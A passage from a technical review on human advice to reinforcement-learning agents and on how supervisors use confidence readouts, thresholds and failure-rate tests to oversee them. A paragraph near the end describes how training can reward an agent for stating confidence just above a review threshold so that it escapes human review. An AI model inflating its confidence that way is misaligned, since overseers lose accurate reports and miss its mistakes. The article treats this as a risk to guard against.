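| Third corridor | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.002 |

Under the separate form, B stays at about 0.24 however many approvals it gets, because its factor can rise only from 0.5 to 1. To raise it further, the teacher would also have to disapprove of A. Under the other form, two approvals multiply the odds of B against A by 0.81/0.01 = 81.

The single-answer assumption can fail when several actions are equally good. Griffith and colleagues made the assumption hold in their experiments by subtracting 10 from the reward for every extra optimal action. Without this change, approving one of two commands that both lead down corridor A would lower the robot's confidence in the other, even though the two are equally good.

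Multiplying correctly combines the two sources if they are independent and each gives the probability that an action is best. The agent in the original paper approximately meets the second condition because it keeps a normal distribution for each Q-value, draws samples from all of them, and counts how often each action's sample is the highest. The corridor robot's softmax probabilities don't have this meaning, so its 0.93 is a preference for B, not a 93% chance that B is best.

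### How much weight the teacher gets

For a softmax agent, the effect of the labels on the log-odds is a separate term:

ln [π(B) / π(A)] = [Q(B) − Q(A)] / T + [Δ(B) − Δ(A)] × ln [C / (1 − C)].

The first term is −1.8 for the corridor robot, and two approvals at C = 0.9 add 4.4, which reverses the robot's preference without changing any Q-value. An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, objected that counting labels in effect turns them into values, which Griffith and colleagues had claimed to avoid. The formula supports this objection with respect to the choice of action, because at this temperature each approval has the same effect as raising B's Q-value by 0.11.

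The size of the second term depends on what the programmer assumes about the teacher. These are the probabilities of B after the same two approvals.

| Assumed reliability | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 |

At a reliability of 0.3, the approvals count against B because the agent assumes the teacher is usually wrong. The effect also doesn't depend on whether the approved action is a good choice. At a reliability of 0.9, two approvals of the third corridor, the robot's worst option, would raise its probability from 3% to 69%. A rise in probability after advice may therefore show only how much weight the programmer has given the teacher.

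Giving advice the wrong weight may not lower an agent's reward. Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher that commented on half of the agent's actions and was right 80% of the time. An agent that assumed the teacher was 55% reliable learned hardly faster than one without advice. An agent that assumed 100% learned faster than one that assumed the true 80%, even though the formula would make it certain of an action after a single approval. The researchers warn that, in general, overestimating reliability can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

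### Advice that comes with its own uncertainty

In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) let the weight vary with each piece of advice. They encode an opinion as belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a. The base rate is the probability to assume without any evidence, which is 0.25 when there are four possible moves. The opinion corresponds to a probability of b + a × u, so if the adviser is completely uncertain, the probability equals the base rate.

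The test problem is a frozen lake, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. An adviser rates a cell from −2 to +2, and the uncertainty of the rating can grow with the adviser's distance from the cell. For example, an adviser in the bottom-left corner of a four-by-four grid gives −2 to a hole three steps away, which is half the largest possible distance. The resulting opinion has b = 0, d = 0.5 and u = 0.5.

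The agent fuses this opinion with its probability of moving into that cell from each neighbouring cell. Before training, this probability p is 0.25. Since the agent's own policy has no uncertainty in this scheme, their fusion rule simplifies to

new odds = old odds × (1 − d) / (1 − b).

The odds fall from 1/3 to 1/6, a probability of 0.143. After rescaling, the agent moves into the hole with a probability of 0.16 and makes each of the other three moves with a probability of 0.28. A rating of +2 for the goal, also with an uncertainty of 0.5, doubles the odds and raises the probability of the final move from 0.25 to 0.35. All these changes occur before the agent takes its first step.

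The lake in the experiments had 144 cells, a fifth of them holes, and the agent received all its advice before the first of 10,000 episodes. A program with full knowledge of the map gave advice on either every cell (100% advice) or only the holes and the goal (20% advice). Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, repeated the test in software that automates sequences of changes to engineering models. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its total reward, averaged over 30 runs, is the average number of successful episodes per run.

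| Uncertainty of the advice | 2024, 100% advice | 2024, 20% advice | 2025, 100% advice | 2025, 20% advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,386 | 9,444 | 9,900 | 9,915 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 7,835 | 9,686 | 8,949 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,218 | 7,974 | 5,216 |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,089 | 5,094 | 2,178 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 878 | 1,503 | 524 |

Without advice, the agent reached the goal 607 times in the 2024 experiments and 698 times in the 2025 experiments. In 2025, therefore, the agent did slightly worse with the most uncertain advice on 20% of the cells than with no advice. Advice from a person who rated only 10% of the cells, with no uncertainty, worked nearly as well as the program's advice. With it, the agent reached the goal 8,908 times in 2024 and 9,768 times in 2025.

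Dagenais and David conclude that even uncertain opinions help, but their experiments don't test advice that might be wrong. The program's ratings followed the true map and were the same at every level of uncertainty, so the experiments only show what happens when an agent gives less weight to correct advice. At zero uncertainty, the formula reduces the chance of stepping into a known hole to zero, so the agent avoids the main dangers from the start.

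The 2025 paper also reports that advised and unadvised agents no longer differed significantly once the uncertainty reached 0.6. That can't be true of every condition. Each total has to lie between 0 and 10,000, which limits how much the runs can vary. There were 30 runs per condition, so the gap between 5,094 and 698 is at least four standard errors.

### Feedback that depends on the current policy

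Advise assumes that a label is a comment on the action alone. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by having people recruited online train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain cells. The dog's behavior was fixed in advance. In the first two episodes it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third it always took the passable route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was too long.

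People rated the first step of that third episode on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good. People praised the step when they saw it as an improvement and criticized the same step when they saw it as a lapse. If a teacher gives feedback this way, the count Δ for an action can fall during training because the agent has got better at the task.

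Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage over what the agent currently does in that state. If the corridor robot always took the third corridor, B would have an advantage of 0.81 − 0.729 = +0.08. If it always took A, B's advantage would be −0.09. As the agent adopts an action, that action's advantage approaches zero, so a trainer who stops giving feedback may be satisfied.

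COACH changes the policy's parameters θ directly after feedback f, with step size α:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s), where ∇π is the direction that raises the action's probability fastest.

If the corridor robot's policy has one adjustable score per corridor and α is 0.5, feedback of +1 for B raises its probability from 0.14 to 0.27, and feedback of +4 raises it to 0.81. The trainer in their robot study had buttons for +1, +4 and −1, so the measured confidence after one press would depend heavily on which button the trainer chose. Unlike the labels in Advise, this feedback leaves no separate term to subtract afterwards.

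A wheeled robot using a variant of this rule learned five behaviors, including following a ball, in under two minutes each. The trainer was one of the researchers, and the results are qualitative. An earlier method called TAMER, which treats feedback as examples of a reward it must learn to predict, failed on two of the five. In one constructed case, the trainer first gave TAMER many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for the same behavior. The robot started to move because the weaker reward had lowered its estimate for staying still. An agent's confidence in an action can therefore fall after praise because of how the learning rule works.

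### Choosing what to ask

A teacher's time is limited, so an agent can use its own confidence to choose which actions to ask about. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise in this way. The agent treats each Q-value as a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a constant divided by the square root of the number of visits. It calculates the probability that each action is best and combines this with the labels so far. After each episode, it asks about the actions it took for which it was most uncertain whether each was best.

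This readout accounts for the amount of experience. Suppose the half-trained corridor robot, which has been down A twice, has been down each of the other corridors 100 times, and the constant is 0.3. The probability that A is best is then about 26%, whereas a softmax at a temperature of 0.05 gives A only 5%. If the robot had been down A 200 times with the same estimate, the probability would be almost zero.

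Uncertainty about an action is greatest when its probability of being best is 1 divided by the number of actions. Ordinary entropy for a yes-or-no question peaks at a probability of one half, so Erskine and colleagues rescale the probability before computing the entropy.

They tested the method with four simulated teachers, whose reliabilities were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The agent estimated these reliabilities as it learned. In one task, it controlled insulin for simulated diabetes patients. The table gives the percentage of time during training that blood glucose stayed in the target range.

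| Simulated patient | No feedback | Random questions | Most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain came from having any feedback at all, and choosing which questions to ask added 5 to 8 percentage points. In grid worlds, choosing the questions had a negligible advantage over asking random ones where many routes led to the goal, and a larger advantage where the agent had to pass through narrow gaps. Erskine and colleagues suggest that high uncertainty in an open map often means that several actions are acceptable, so an answer helps little.

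Both features of this method complicate a before-and-after comparison. When the agent revises its estimate of a teacher's reliability, its confidence changes in every action that teacher has labelled. If the estimate rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the corridor robot's probability of B would rise from 0.26 to 0.93 without any new advice about B. The agent also asks about the actions it is most uncertain about, whose readings are the most likely to change even without an answer. A supervisor can correct for this by withholding the answers to a random half of the questions and comparing the two halves.

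### A controlled before-and-after test

The main control is an identical copy of the agent that trains for the same time without the guidance. A complete test also measures the agent's confidence in states similar to those where it received guidance, and measures confidence again after the guidance stops.

1. Save a checkpoint just before the guidance and make two copies. Give the guidance to one of them.
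2. Choose three groups of probe states in advance: states with advice, similar states without advice, and unrelated states.
3. Train both copies for the same number of steps, and measure both on all the probe states at the same temperature, averaging over a short burst of checkpoints.
4. Switch the advice off in the advised copy and measure again, first without further training and then after both copies have trained on without advice.
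5. Make both copies take the advised action many times from the same state, and count how often they complete the task.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with several pairs of copies.

Suppose that the probability of the recommended action starts at 0.30 everywhere, and that the results are as follows. All these figures are invented.

| Probe states | Before | After, advised copy | After, twin | Difference |
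|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Similar, without advice | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reading at the advised states rose by 0.32. The twin's rose by 0.11 without any advice, so the effect of the guidance is the remaining 0.21. At the similar states the same difference is only 0.03, so nearly all of the effect is in the situations the person commented on.

Whether 0.03 is disappointing depends on whether the method is meant to generalise across states. Advise keeps separate labels for each state, so its advice can affect other states only through the experience the agent later collects. In contrast, *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, trains a neural network on the feedback so that it also covers states the teacher never saw. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) gives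 advice in ordinary language, partly because language should help the agent apply the advice in many states. For such methods, a rise at similar states is intended, so only unrelated states can serve as a comparison unaffected by the advice.

The 0.21 difference may come entirely from the weight given to the teacher's advice. Suppose the advised copy's reading falls from 0.62 to 0.45 when the supervisor removes the advice term, without further training. Then the advice term accounted for 0.17 of the difference, and the remaining 0.04 is a change in the agent's own policy, probably from trying the recommended action more often. If this remaining gap grows as both copies continue training without advice, the agent's experience is supporting the recommendation. If it closes, the advice has had no lasting effect on the reading.

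Some methods phase the advice out themselves. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the agent adds the advice to its Q-values with a weight that shrinks to zero before training ends. The agent found the best policy even with a bad adviser. Because the weight reaches zero, confidence measured at the end of training includes no direct contribution from the adviser. During the phase-out, though, confidence in a recommended action can fall simply because the weight is shrinking. Reward shaping has no advice term to remove, so the supervisor has to stop the bonus and wait for the Q-values to settle again.

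The same design can measure the effect of an instruction to a language-model agent, and it takes less compute because it requires no training. The twin is the same model given the same text without the instruction. A third version with an irrelevant instruction of similar length would show whether any added text has the same effect.

Step 5 is necessary because guidance can change the agent's preference without improving its chance of completing the task. For example, the advised copy may prefer the recommended action more strongly than the other copy does, even though both complete the task in 60% of attempts when they take that action.

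A single pair of copies isn't enough to rule out chance. If five pairs gave differences of 0.35, 0.02, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.30, the average would be 0.21 with a standard error of 0.06, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. An average difference of 0.03 at the similar states, with the same spread, would be indistinguishable from zero.

### Controls in published studies

Published studies often include an agent without advice, but mostly to compare rewards. Griffith and colleagues compared average reward with and without advice over 500 runs. Erskine and colleagues added the random questions, which separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of choosing what to ask. MacGlashan and colleagues had no untrained robot for comparison, but it would have shown little because their robot learned only from feedback. None of them tracked confidence in an advised action against a twin and similar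 unadvised states, then measured it again after the advice stopped. No published study seems to combine these controls.

Dagenais and David (2024) came closest to measuring the effect of new guidance. They mapped the probability of the preferred move in every cell at the end of training. These probabilities were generally higher in advised agents than in unadvised ones, and the advised agents had explored more of the lake. However, the advice had already shifted some of the probabilities before the first episode. Mapping the policy at that point too would show how much of the final difference came from the advice and how much from 10,000 episodes of experience.

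## What a human supervisor can do with the readings

A supervisor can use confidence readings to decide which moments of an agent's behavior to watch, when the agent should ask for help, and whether to let an action go ahead. The last use is the riskiest, because nobody will look at an action that goes ahead unchecked unless something goes wrong.

### Choosing which moments to watch

Whole episodes take a long time to watch, and in most moments little depends on what the agent does. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only the critical states, where the choice of action matters a great deal. One way to find these is to look for states where the policy's entropy is low. The other uses Q-values and counts a state as critical if

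max Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions > t, where t is a threshold.

For the corridor robot, the left side is 0.9 − 0.813 = 0.087. If its worst corridor led to a stairwell instead, with a Q-value of −1, the left side would be 0.66. The action gap would still be 0.09, because it depends only on the two best actions.

Huang and colleagues found the Q-value version more reliable. They trained their agents with an entropy bonus, and a policy trained this way can raise its entropy without changing its behavior. For example, if the simulator reduces every steering command above 1 to 1, the policy can spread its probability over many commands above 1 that all have the same effect.

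The supervisor then compares the agent's critical states with the ones she considers critical. If she thinks a car must brake for pedestrians, but the agent's critical states include no such scene, she should be ready to take control in those scenes. Someone who knows the task can often tell whether an agent is indifferent between actions or inexperienced, which its action probabilities alone don't show.

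In the first of two experiments, 72 people recruited online judged an agent playing Pong. Most saw a set of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand, in some cases with a deliberate error. The rest learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. People who saw the agent make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it significantly less than people who saw a correct set. Leaving out a critical state, or including a harmless one, did not significantly lower trust. People therefore noticed wrong actions more readily than errors in which states the agent treated as critical, although a supervisor who isn't shown a critical state may not know to take over when it occurs.

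The second experiment used two policies that steered a car on a simulated highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps, and the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, a one-minute drive by each, or each policy's behavior in random states. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in a series of new situations. Those who had seen critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from the less-trained policy. The other two groups' ratings did not differ significantly between the policies. Differences in trust ratings were mostly in the same direction but were not significant.

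This result is encouraging for someone comparing checkpoints, because the two policies had trained for different lengths of time and crashed at nearly the same rate. But it comes from a single pair of policies, so critical states may not reveal the weaknesses of other half-trained agents.

### Which clips give a fair picture

Moments with large differences in Q-value tend to show an agent at its best. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether other kinds of moments give people a more accurate picture of an agent. They trained three agents on Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then jump across logs to cross a river. The first agent was well tuned and reached level 4.6 on average. The second could see cars from too far away, which made it overcautious, and it reached level 2.0. The third received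 a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the reward for getting a frog across, and it never got past level 1.

The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of video summary, with all three agents side by side, and rated how far each agent could get and how much help it needed. The table shows how much these ratings differed from the agents' actual relative performance, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1.

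| Clips shown | Level reached | Need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Confident moments | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Unconfident moments | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Both of these | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Both of these | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a bad to a good situation | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Sequeira and Gervasio recommend showing people a mixture of clips from both ends of a scale. Their results support this for common and rare situations, where clips of either kind alone badly misled people on one of the questions. For confidence, the mixture was no better overall than clips of confident moments alone. Their confidence measure was also unusual. It was based on how evenly an agent had spread its actions in a state over 4,000 episodes, half of them during training. An agent could therefore count as unconfident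 in a state because it had tried many actions there early on, even if it later settled on one.

Participants were about equally confident in their answers whichever clips they had seen, so they had little sign when a summary misled them. No kind of clip revealed that the third agent's difficulty was the river, and participants thought it needed practice everywhere. Its Q-value for jumping towards the water was far below its Q-values for the other actions, so it strongly preferred to stay away, and a search for hesitant moments would have missed the problem.

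All the clips were recorded after training, and the participants thought they were watching human players. The study therefore doesn't show whether clips can help people notice a change from one checkpoint to the next.

### Tracing a drop in confidence

A developer can also use a reading to find a particular moment and help explain it. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that commands four types of unit in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its main goal is to destroy an enemy command centre. It succeeded in 36% of 1,000 test games, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the rest. For each unit type, they computed confidence as 1 minus twice the normalised entropy, which gives a scale from −1 to 1.

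The agent was usually very confident when giving orders to its Banshees, aircraft that the command centre's defenders can't shoot down. In one game, this confidence suddenly dropped around step 85. The replay showed that the Banshees had stopped attacking the command centre and turned away, while the agent's units had begun to target enemy infantry.

To find out which features of the game were associated with the drop in confidence, the researchers trained a second model to predict the confidence reading from 529 features, such as the health of each force. They applied SHAP, a method that takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. They concluded that confidence fell because the Banshees had to help the ground units, and suggested keeping ground units out of fights when aircraft are available. They did not test whether this would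 win more games.

SHAP explains the second model, not the agent, so the explanation is only as accurate as that model. The researchers checked the model's accuracy on a random fifth of the time steps, but those steps came from the same games as the training data. A test step would often have had an almost identical neighbour in the training set, so the model may be less accurate on new games.

Low confidence was also an imperfect guide to failure. When the researchers grouped the games by their readings, mean confidence was 0.36 in a group where Banshees destroyed the command centre and 0.31 in a group that included many failed infantry attacks. The agent's value estimates differed much more, at 0.04 and −0.39 on the same scale. In *IxDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio similarly found that groups of episodes from the arcade game Breakout differed mainly in estimated value and the spread of predicted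 returns, not in confidence. A supervisor looking for weak spots should therefore check the value estimates as well.

### Deciding when the agent should ask

Whether an agent should ask for help depends on how much the help would improve the outcome, compared with the effort of giving it. Low confidence is not always a good reason to ask, because an uncertain agent may recover on its own. An adviser may also catch a mistake that a confident agent is about to make.

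Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, trained a small controller called ARIA to make this decision for a language-model agent. The adviser is a stronger and more expensive language model, not a person. At certain points in a task, such as before the next instruction or just before delivery, ARIA chooses whether to consult the adviser. It learns from the return

G = S − κ × (number of consultations),

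where S is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and κ is the price of one consultation. In the main experiments, κ is 0.10 times the cost of one consultation divided by the average cost per task of consulting at every opportunity. If one consultation costs a quarter of that total, κ is 0.025. Asking then pays off if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points, assuming that it doesn't change how often the agent asks later.

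ARIA doesn't use the agent's confidence. It distinguishes only 24 situations, defined by the stage of the task (four categories), the recent output (absent, clean or containing an error), and whether the agent has already had advice. For each situation, it learns the average return from consulting and from not consulting. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed under different rules for consulting, with at most four consultations per task.

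| When the adviser is consulted | Software repair | Terminal tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| When the system's own language model decides | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
| At random moments | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
| By fixed rules, such as at the start and end | 41.3 | 34.7 | 83.3 |
| At every opportunity | 34.0 | 35.3 | 87.5 |
| When ARIA decides | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
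| Stronger model does the whole task | 62.0 | 51.3 | 98.3 |

When the system's own language model controlled requests for advice, they were too rare and too late. On software repair, it made only 0.41 requests per task, and 77% of them came in the final third of the task. ARIA made 2.78 requests per task. When requests were made at random, they were almost as frequent (2.53 per task), but the system completed 20 percentage points fewer tasks than with ARIA, so timing made a large difference. ARIA's 7-point lead over fixed rules is less certain and could be due to chance, because there were only 50 software tasks, each run three times.

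The best timing also varied with the task. In software repair, just over half of ARIA's consultations came right before delivery, while in customer service 82% came in the later part of the work before delivery. A rule that works in one setting may therefore do poorly in another. Sowietzki and colleagues did not compare ARIA with a rule that asks whenever a numerical confidence readout is low, so their results don't show which is better.

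Asking is only useful if the agent acts on the answer. Of the software tasks that still failed with ARIA, 58% failed mainly because the agent ignored the advice. People who checked cases of this kind confirmed that the advice was relevant and had reached the agent. A supervisor who answers an agent's questions should therefore check whether it acts on the answers.

### Why thresholds go out of date

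A simpler rule is to send an action to a person whenever its confidence score is below a threshold. Suppose an agent makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 actions, and the threshold sends 40 of the mistakes and 150 correct actions to review. After more training, the agent still makes 60 mistakes per 1,000 actions, but all the scores have risen, so the same threshold sends only 10 of the mistakes and 30 correct actions to review.

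| | Before more training | After more training |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent to review | 190 | 40 |
| Mistakes among them | 40 (21%) | 10 (25%) |
| Share of all mistakes caught | 67% | 17% |
| Mistakes that get through | 20 | 50 |
| Mistakes per 100 unreviewed actions | 2.5 | 5.2 |

The number of mistakes that get through has more than doubled, but the reviewer never sees them. To the reviewer, this looks like progress, because the workload has dropped by almost four-fifths and the share of mistakes in the queue has barely changed.

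If training has raised the scores without changing their order, the supervisor can raise the threshold to match. Reviewing the 190 lowest-scoring actions would again catch 40 mistakes. The supervisor could also review a fixed share of actions, such as the lowest-scoring 19%, which keeps the workload constant even if the scores drift. Neither fix works if the order has changed, as it can when an estimator loses accuracy after further training. The supervisor then has to refit the estimator on new outcomes.

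To find out which has happened, someone has to check a fairly large random sample of the actions that were not sent to review. In a sample of 100, the supervisor would expect to find two or three mistakes before the extra training and about five afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 400, the expected numbers are 10 and 21, which is a much clearer difference. Checking this many actions takes a lot of work, so it is most worthwhile after a long stretch of training or when the number of actions sent to review changes suddenly.

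### How people respond to a confidence score

The effect of a confidence score depends on how the person seeing it interprets it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had people identify which of three American cities a photo showed. Each participant gave an answer, saw an AI system's suggestion and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The suggestions were right 70% of the time for everyone, but the average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The two experiments had 126 participants each. In the second, participants were told whether their system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and received feedback during ten practice tasks. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's suggestions added to participants' accuracy in the 30 tasks that followed.

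| Average stated confidence | Gain without warning or feedback | Gain with both |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (correct) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 | 8.0 |

An error of 10 percentage points in average confidence, in either direction, removed about 40% of the benefit. Without help, only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated system recognised the problem. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the system was overconfident and rejected more correct ones when it was underconfident.

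With the warning and feedback, about three-quarters recognised the problem, but their results did not improve significantly. People with the overconfident system accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more correct ones. They had lost trust in both the scores and the suggestions, although the suggestions were as accurate as before. Telling a supervisor that a readout is too high may not be enough, and correcting the number before showing it would be better.

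People can learn to make the correction themselves under favourable conditions. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people judged over 50 trials whether an AI system's answer was right, and got feedback immediately after each one. The only useful clue was the system's stated confidence, which was roughly calibrated, too high, too low or reversed (high confidence meant a wrong answer), depending on the group.

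| Stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in which a person turns the stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that the answer is right:

log-odds of v = b + w × (log-odds of c).

Here b is general trust in the system and w is sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the surprise, which is 1 − v if the answer was right and −v if it was wrong. The change in w is also multiplied by the log-odds of c. The average participant started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so an answer with a stated confidence of 90% had a perceived chance of 89% of being right. If that answer is wrong and the learning rate for both is 0.2, b falls to 0.42 and w to 0.30,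 and the next answer with 90% confidence has a perceived chance of only 75%.

With reversed scores, w has to become negative. In the group that saw reversed scores, 44% of people did not learn to judge reliably, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. For those people, w ended up near zero, which means they had stopped using the scores but had not learned to interpret them in reverse.

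The task was much easier than supervising a real agent. The score distributions imply an AUROC of about 0.998 before rounding, while many readouts tested on real agents score between 0.6 and 0.85. The relation between confidence and correctness also stayed fixed for all 50 trials, and feedback came after every trial. With a real agent, training could change that relation while the supervisor is still learning it, and some outcomes take a long time to appear. Neither of these studies tested people supervising an agent during training, so we don't know how well a supervisor could keep up with such changes.

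### Conditions for relying on a readout

Before letting an agent take high-scoring actions without review, a supervisor should check the readout's calibration on recent outcomes from the current checkpoint. If the rule will let through every action scored above 95%, the check should focus on how often those actions succeed. With 200 such actions and a success rate of 95%, the standard error of that rate is about 1.5 percentage points.

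Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration in unfamiliar states. Suppose that a readout gives each of 1,000 actions a 95% chance of success. The 950 actions in familiar states succeed 96% of the time, while the 50 in unfamiliar states succeed 60% of the time. The overall success rate is 94.2%, close to the stated 95%. The supervisor therefore needs a separate test on situations kept out of training, including some where the agent is known to fail. A readout may do badly there, as policy entropy did on new CoinRun levels.

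The readout also has to be stable across neighbouring checkpoints, since policy churn can change an agent's preferred action within a few updates. If confidence in the same action ranges from 80% to 96% across checkpoints saved a few updates apart, whether the action passes a 90% threshold is largely a matter of chance. The supervisor could cautiously use the lowest score, but this would send more actions to review.

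Finally, training must not reward the agent for looking confident, and it can do so even if the score is not part of the reward. Suppose a review delays the agent by ten steps and the discount factor is 0.99. The delay reduces the value of a later reward by almost 10%, so an agent that states its own confidence can get more reward by giving a number just above the threshold for review. Training would then gradually raise the scores even if the actions did not improve. The supervisor can avoid this by leaving reviewed episodes out of training or by not counting the delay. Rewarding accurate confidence also helps if the penalty for a wrong number outweighs the gain from avoiding review.

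### Failure rates over whole episodes

Even a readout that meets these conditions doesn't show how often the agent fails at its task. A supervisor can measure that directly by running complete episodes and counting the failures. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal acceptance test for agents bought from an outside supplier, where the buyer can see only the action the agent returns for each observation.

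An episode counts as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a limit on unsafe behavior. Combining the two matters because an agent that ends every episode immediately would never break a safety rule, but it would also never do its job. From k failures in N episodes, the method computes an upper bound p on the true failure rate by solving

P(k or fewer failures in N episodes, if the failure rate is p) = δ,

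where 1 − δ is the desired confidence level. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is valid for any number of episodes. With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − p)ᴺ = δ. These are some values for 95% confidence.

| Episodes | Failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

GS and colleagues repeat the test with different amounts of random noise added to the agent's observations and actions. The agent's safe operating range is the set of combinations for which the bound stays below the buyer's limit. Testing many combinations again raises the risk of selecting some that passed by chance. With 25 independent tests at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 72%, so the buyer should require a higher confidence level for each. Random noise also covers only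 some of the ways the world can change. For example, it would not move the coin in CoinRun to a new place.

Unlike any readout for a single action, the bound has a clear meaning, because it comes from counting failures. But it applies only to a fixed policy under the tested conditions, and strictly speaking each learning update creates a new policy. Testing 100 checkpoints with 299 episodes each would take 29,900 episodes, which is feasible in many simulators but rarely with a physical robot. The bound also doesn't show which action is about to go wrong. An agent that fails in 1% of episodes may fail every time in one particular situation.

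A supervisor can use episode tests to decide whether a checkpoint is good enough to use, and per-action readouts to decide which of its actions to review. Episode tests can also show whether the readout is worth using. The supervisor would run one set of episodes in which a person reviews the 19% of actions with the lowest scores, and another in which the person reviews a random 19%. If the failure rates are about the same, the scores are not improving the review.
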